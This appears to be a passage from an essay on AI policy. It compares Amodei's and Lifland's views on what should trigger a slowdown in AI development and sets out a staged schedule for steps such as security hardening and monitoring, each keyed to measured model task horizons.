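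Amodei and Lifland disagree about what should trigger a slowdown in AI development. Amodei prefers to block training or release when safeguards have not kept up with a model's abilities, because this rewards companies for making AI safer. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Given the current science of risk assessment, Lifland expects every decision to block a model to be open to dispute. A cap avoids much of that dispute, but it slows careful developers as well as careless ones.

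The objection about rivals has had the most influence on what companies promise. Anthropic's scaling policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The argument is that careful developers who fall behind lose the ability to do useful safety research. A reader of StanislavKrym's post gave an illustrative example in which AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if anyone else does, so Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome if it stopped alone and lost the lead.

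Those numbers support a much weaker conclusion about short delays. If a delay has a 10% chance of handing the lead to a rival, it lowers the chance of a good outcome by 10% of the 20-point difference, or 2 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile if the extra preparation raises that chance by more than 2 points. The 80% and 60% also reflect how a developer's supporters judge its merits, and every other company's supporters could produce similar figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. On that view, the difference between the leaders is small, so falling behind does less harm.

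The objection is stronger for long delays. Amodei estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months, and considers a full stop both infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead. The United States should therefore, in Lifland's view, pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they can without losing to China.

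A developer acting alone can still reduce the cost of all three problems by taking steps in stages. The early-warning formula gives each step its own trigger, depending on how long that step takes:

| Step | Time needed | Start when the measured horizon reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Harden security | 14 months | 53 hours |
| Install monitoring and controls | 6 months | 210 hours |
| Have outsiders assess the newest model | 3 months | 350 hours |
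| Stop using the newest models for research | None, if someone has the authority | 600 hours |

These levels use the same 2,000-hour threshold, 4-month doubling time and allowance for measurement error as before. The most expensive step comes last because it takes effect immediately. A false alarm at 53 hours would therefore lead only to some early security work, which the developer would need eventually. The developer should also publish the conditions for reversing each step, such as two successive tests below the trigger or an outside assessment that the safeguards are adequate.

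Sarma and colleagues recommend strategies that can be adjusted later, since experts may keep disagreeing until events settle the matter. They also recommend checks much more often than once a year. They acknowledge that many preparations would not be finished in time on the shortest credible timelines, and advise starting immediately with those that can be done quickly. The first trigger in the table is less than half a doubling above the 40-hour horizon of the best models METR had measured by November. At the current pace, models would reach that trigger in less than two months, and developers that haven't begun hardening their security should begin by then.
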